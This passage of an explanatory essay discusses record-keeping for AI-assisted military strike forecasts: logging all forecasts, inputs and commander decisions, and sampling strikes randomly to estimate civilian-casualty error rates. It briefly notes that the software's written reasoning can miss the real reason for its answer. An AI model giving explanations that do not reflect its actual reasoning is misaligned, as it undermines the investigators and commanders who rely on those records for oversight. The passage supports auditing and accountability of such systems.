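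But a list of incidents can't show how often a forecast fails. If a unit reports six strikes in which far more civilians died than predicted, the system may have failed in six of ten strikes or in six of 1,000. The list would also miss strikes that succeeded by luck, such as one on an apartment block that the software wrongly classified as uninhabited, on an evening when the residents happened to be out. CSET comes closer to solving this by also recommending that units share performance metrics with data scientists as part of regular certification. The same officer could keep both records and mark the incidents in the full list of forecasts.

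Rosen and Anderson-Samways would also preserve the software's written reasoning. That may help an investigator find a wrong assumption. But such explanations can miss the real reason for an answer, so the staff should keep the inputs too and be able to rerun the question.

The outcome is the hardest entry to complete. A personnel report eventually lists a battalion's dead, but there may be nobody to count the civilians killed in a collapsed building behind enemy lines. According to Just Security, no treaty clearly requires a review after an attack, though 88 states have endorsed a non-binding declaration that recognises the importance of recording civilian casualties. If a force can't investigate every strike, it should investigate a random sample. Investigating only the sites troops can reach, or those journalists ask about, would give a misleading error rate.

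Units can start before a new directive is issued. An article on command responsibility in The Cove, an Australian Army website, offers five draft procedures for units to use because formal doctrine isn't out yet. The software can save the question, inputs, estimate and range automatically, so the commander would only have to add the decision and a sentence or two of reasons to complete the one-page record. Officers may write less candidly if their reasons can be used to end their careers. A military could keep the record out of disciplinary hearings, but that would make it harder for the families of the dead to find out who was responsible.
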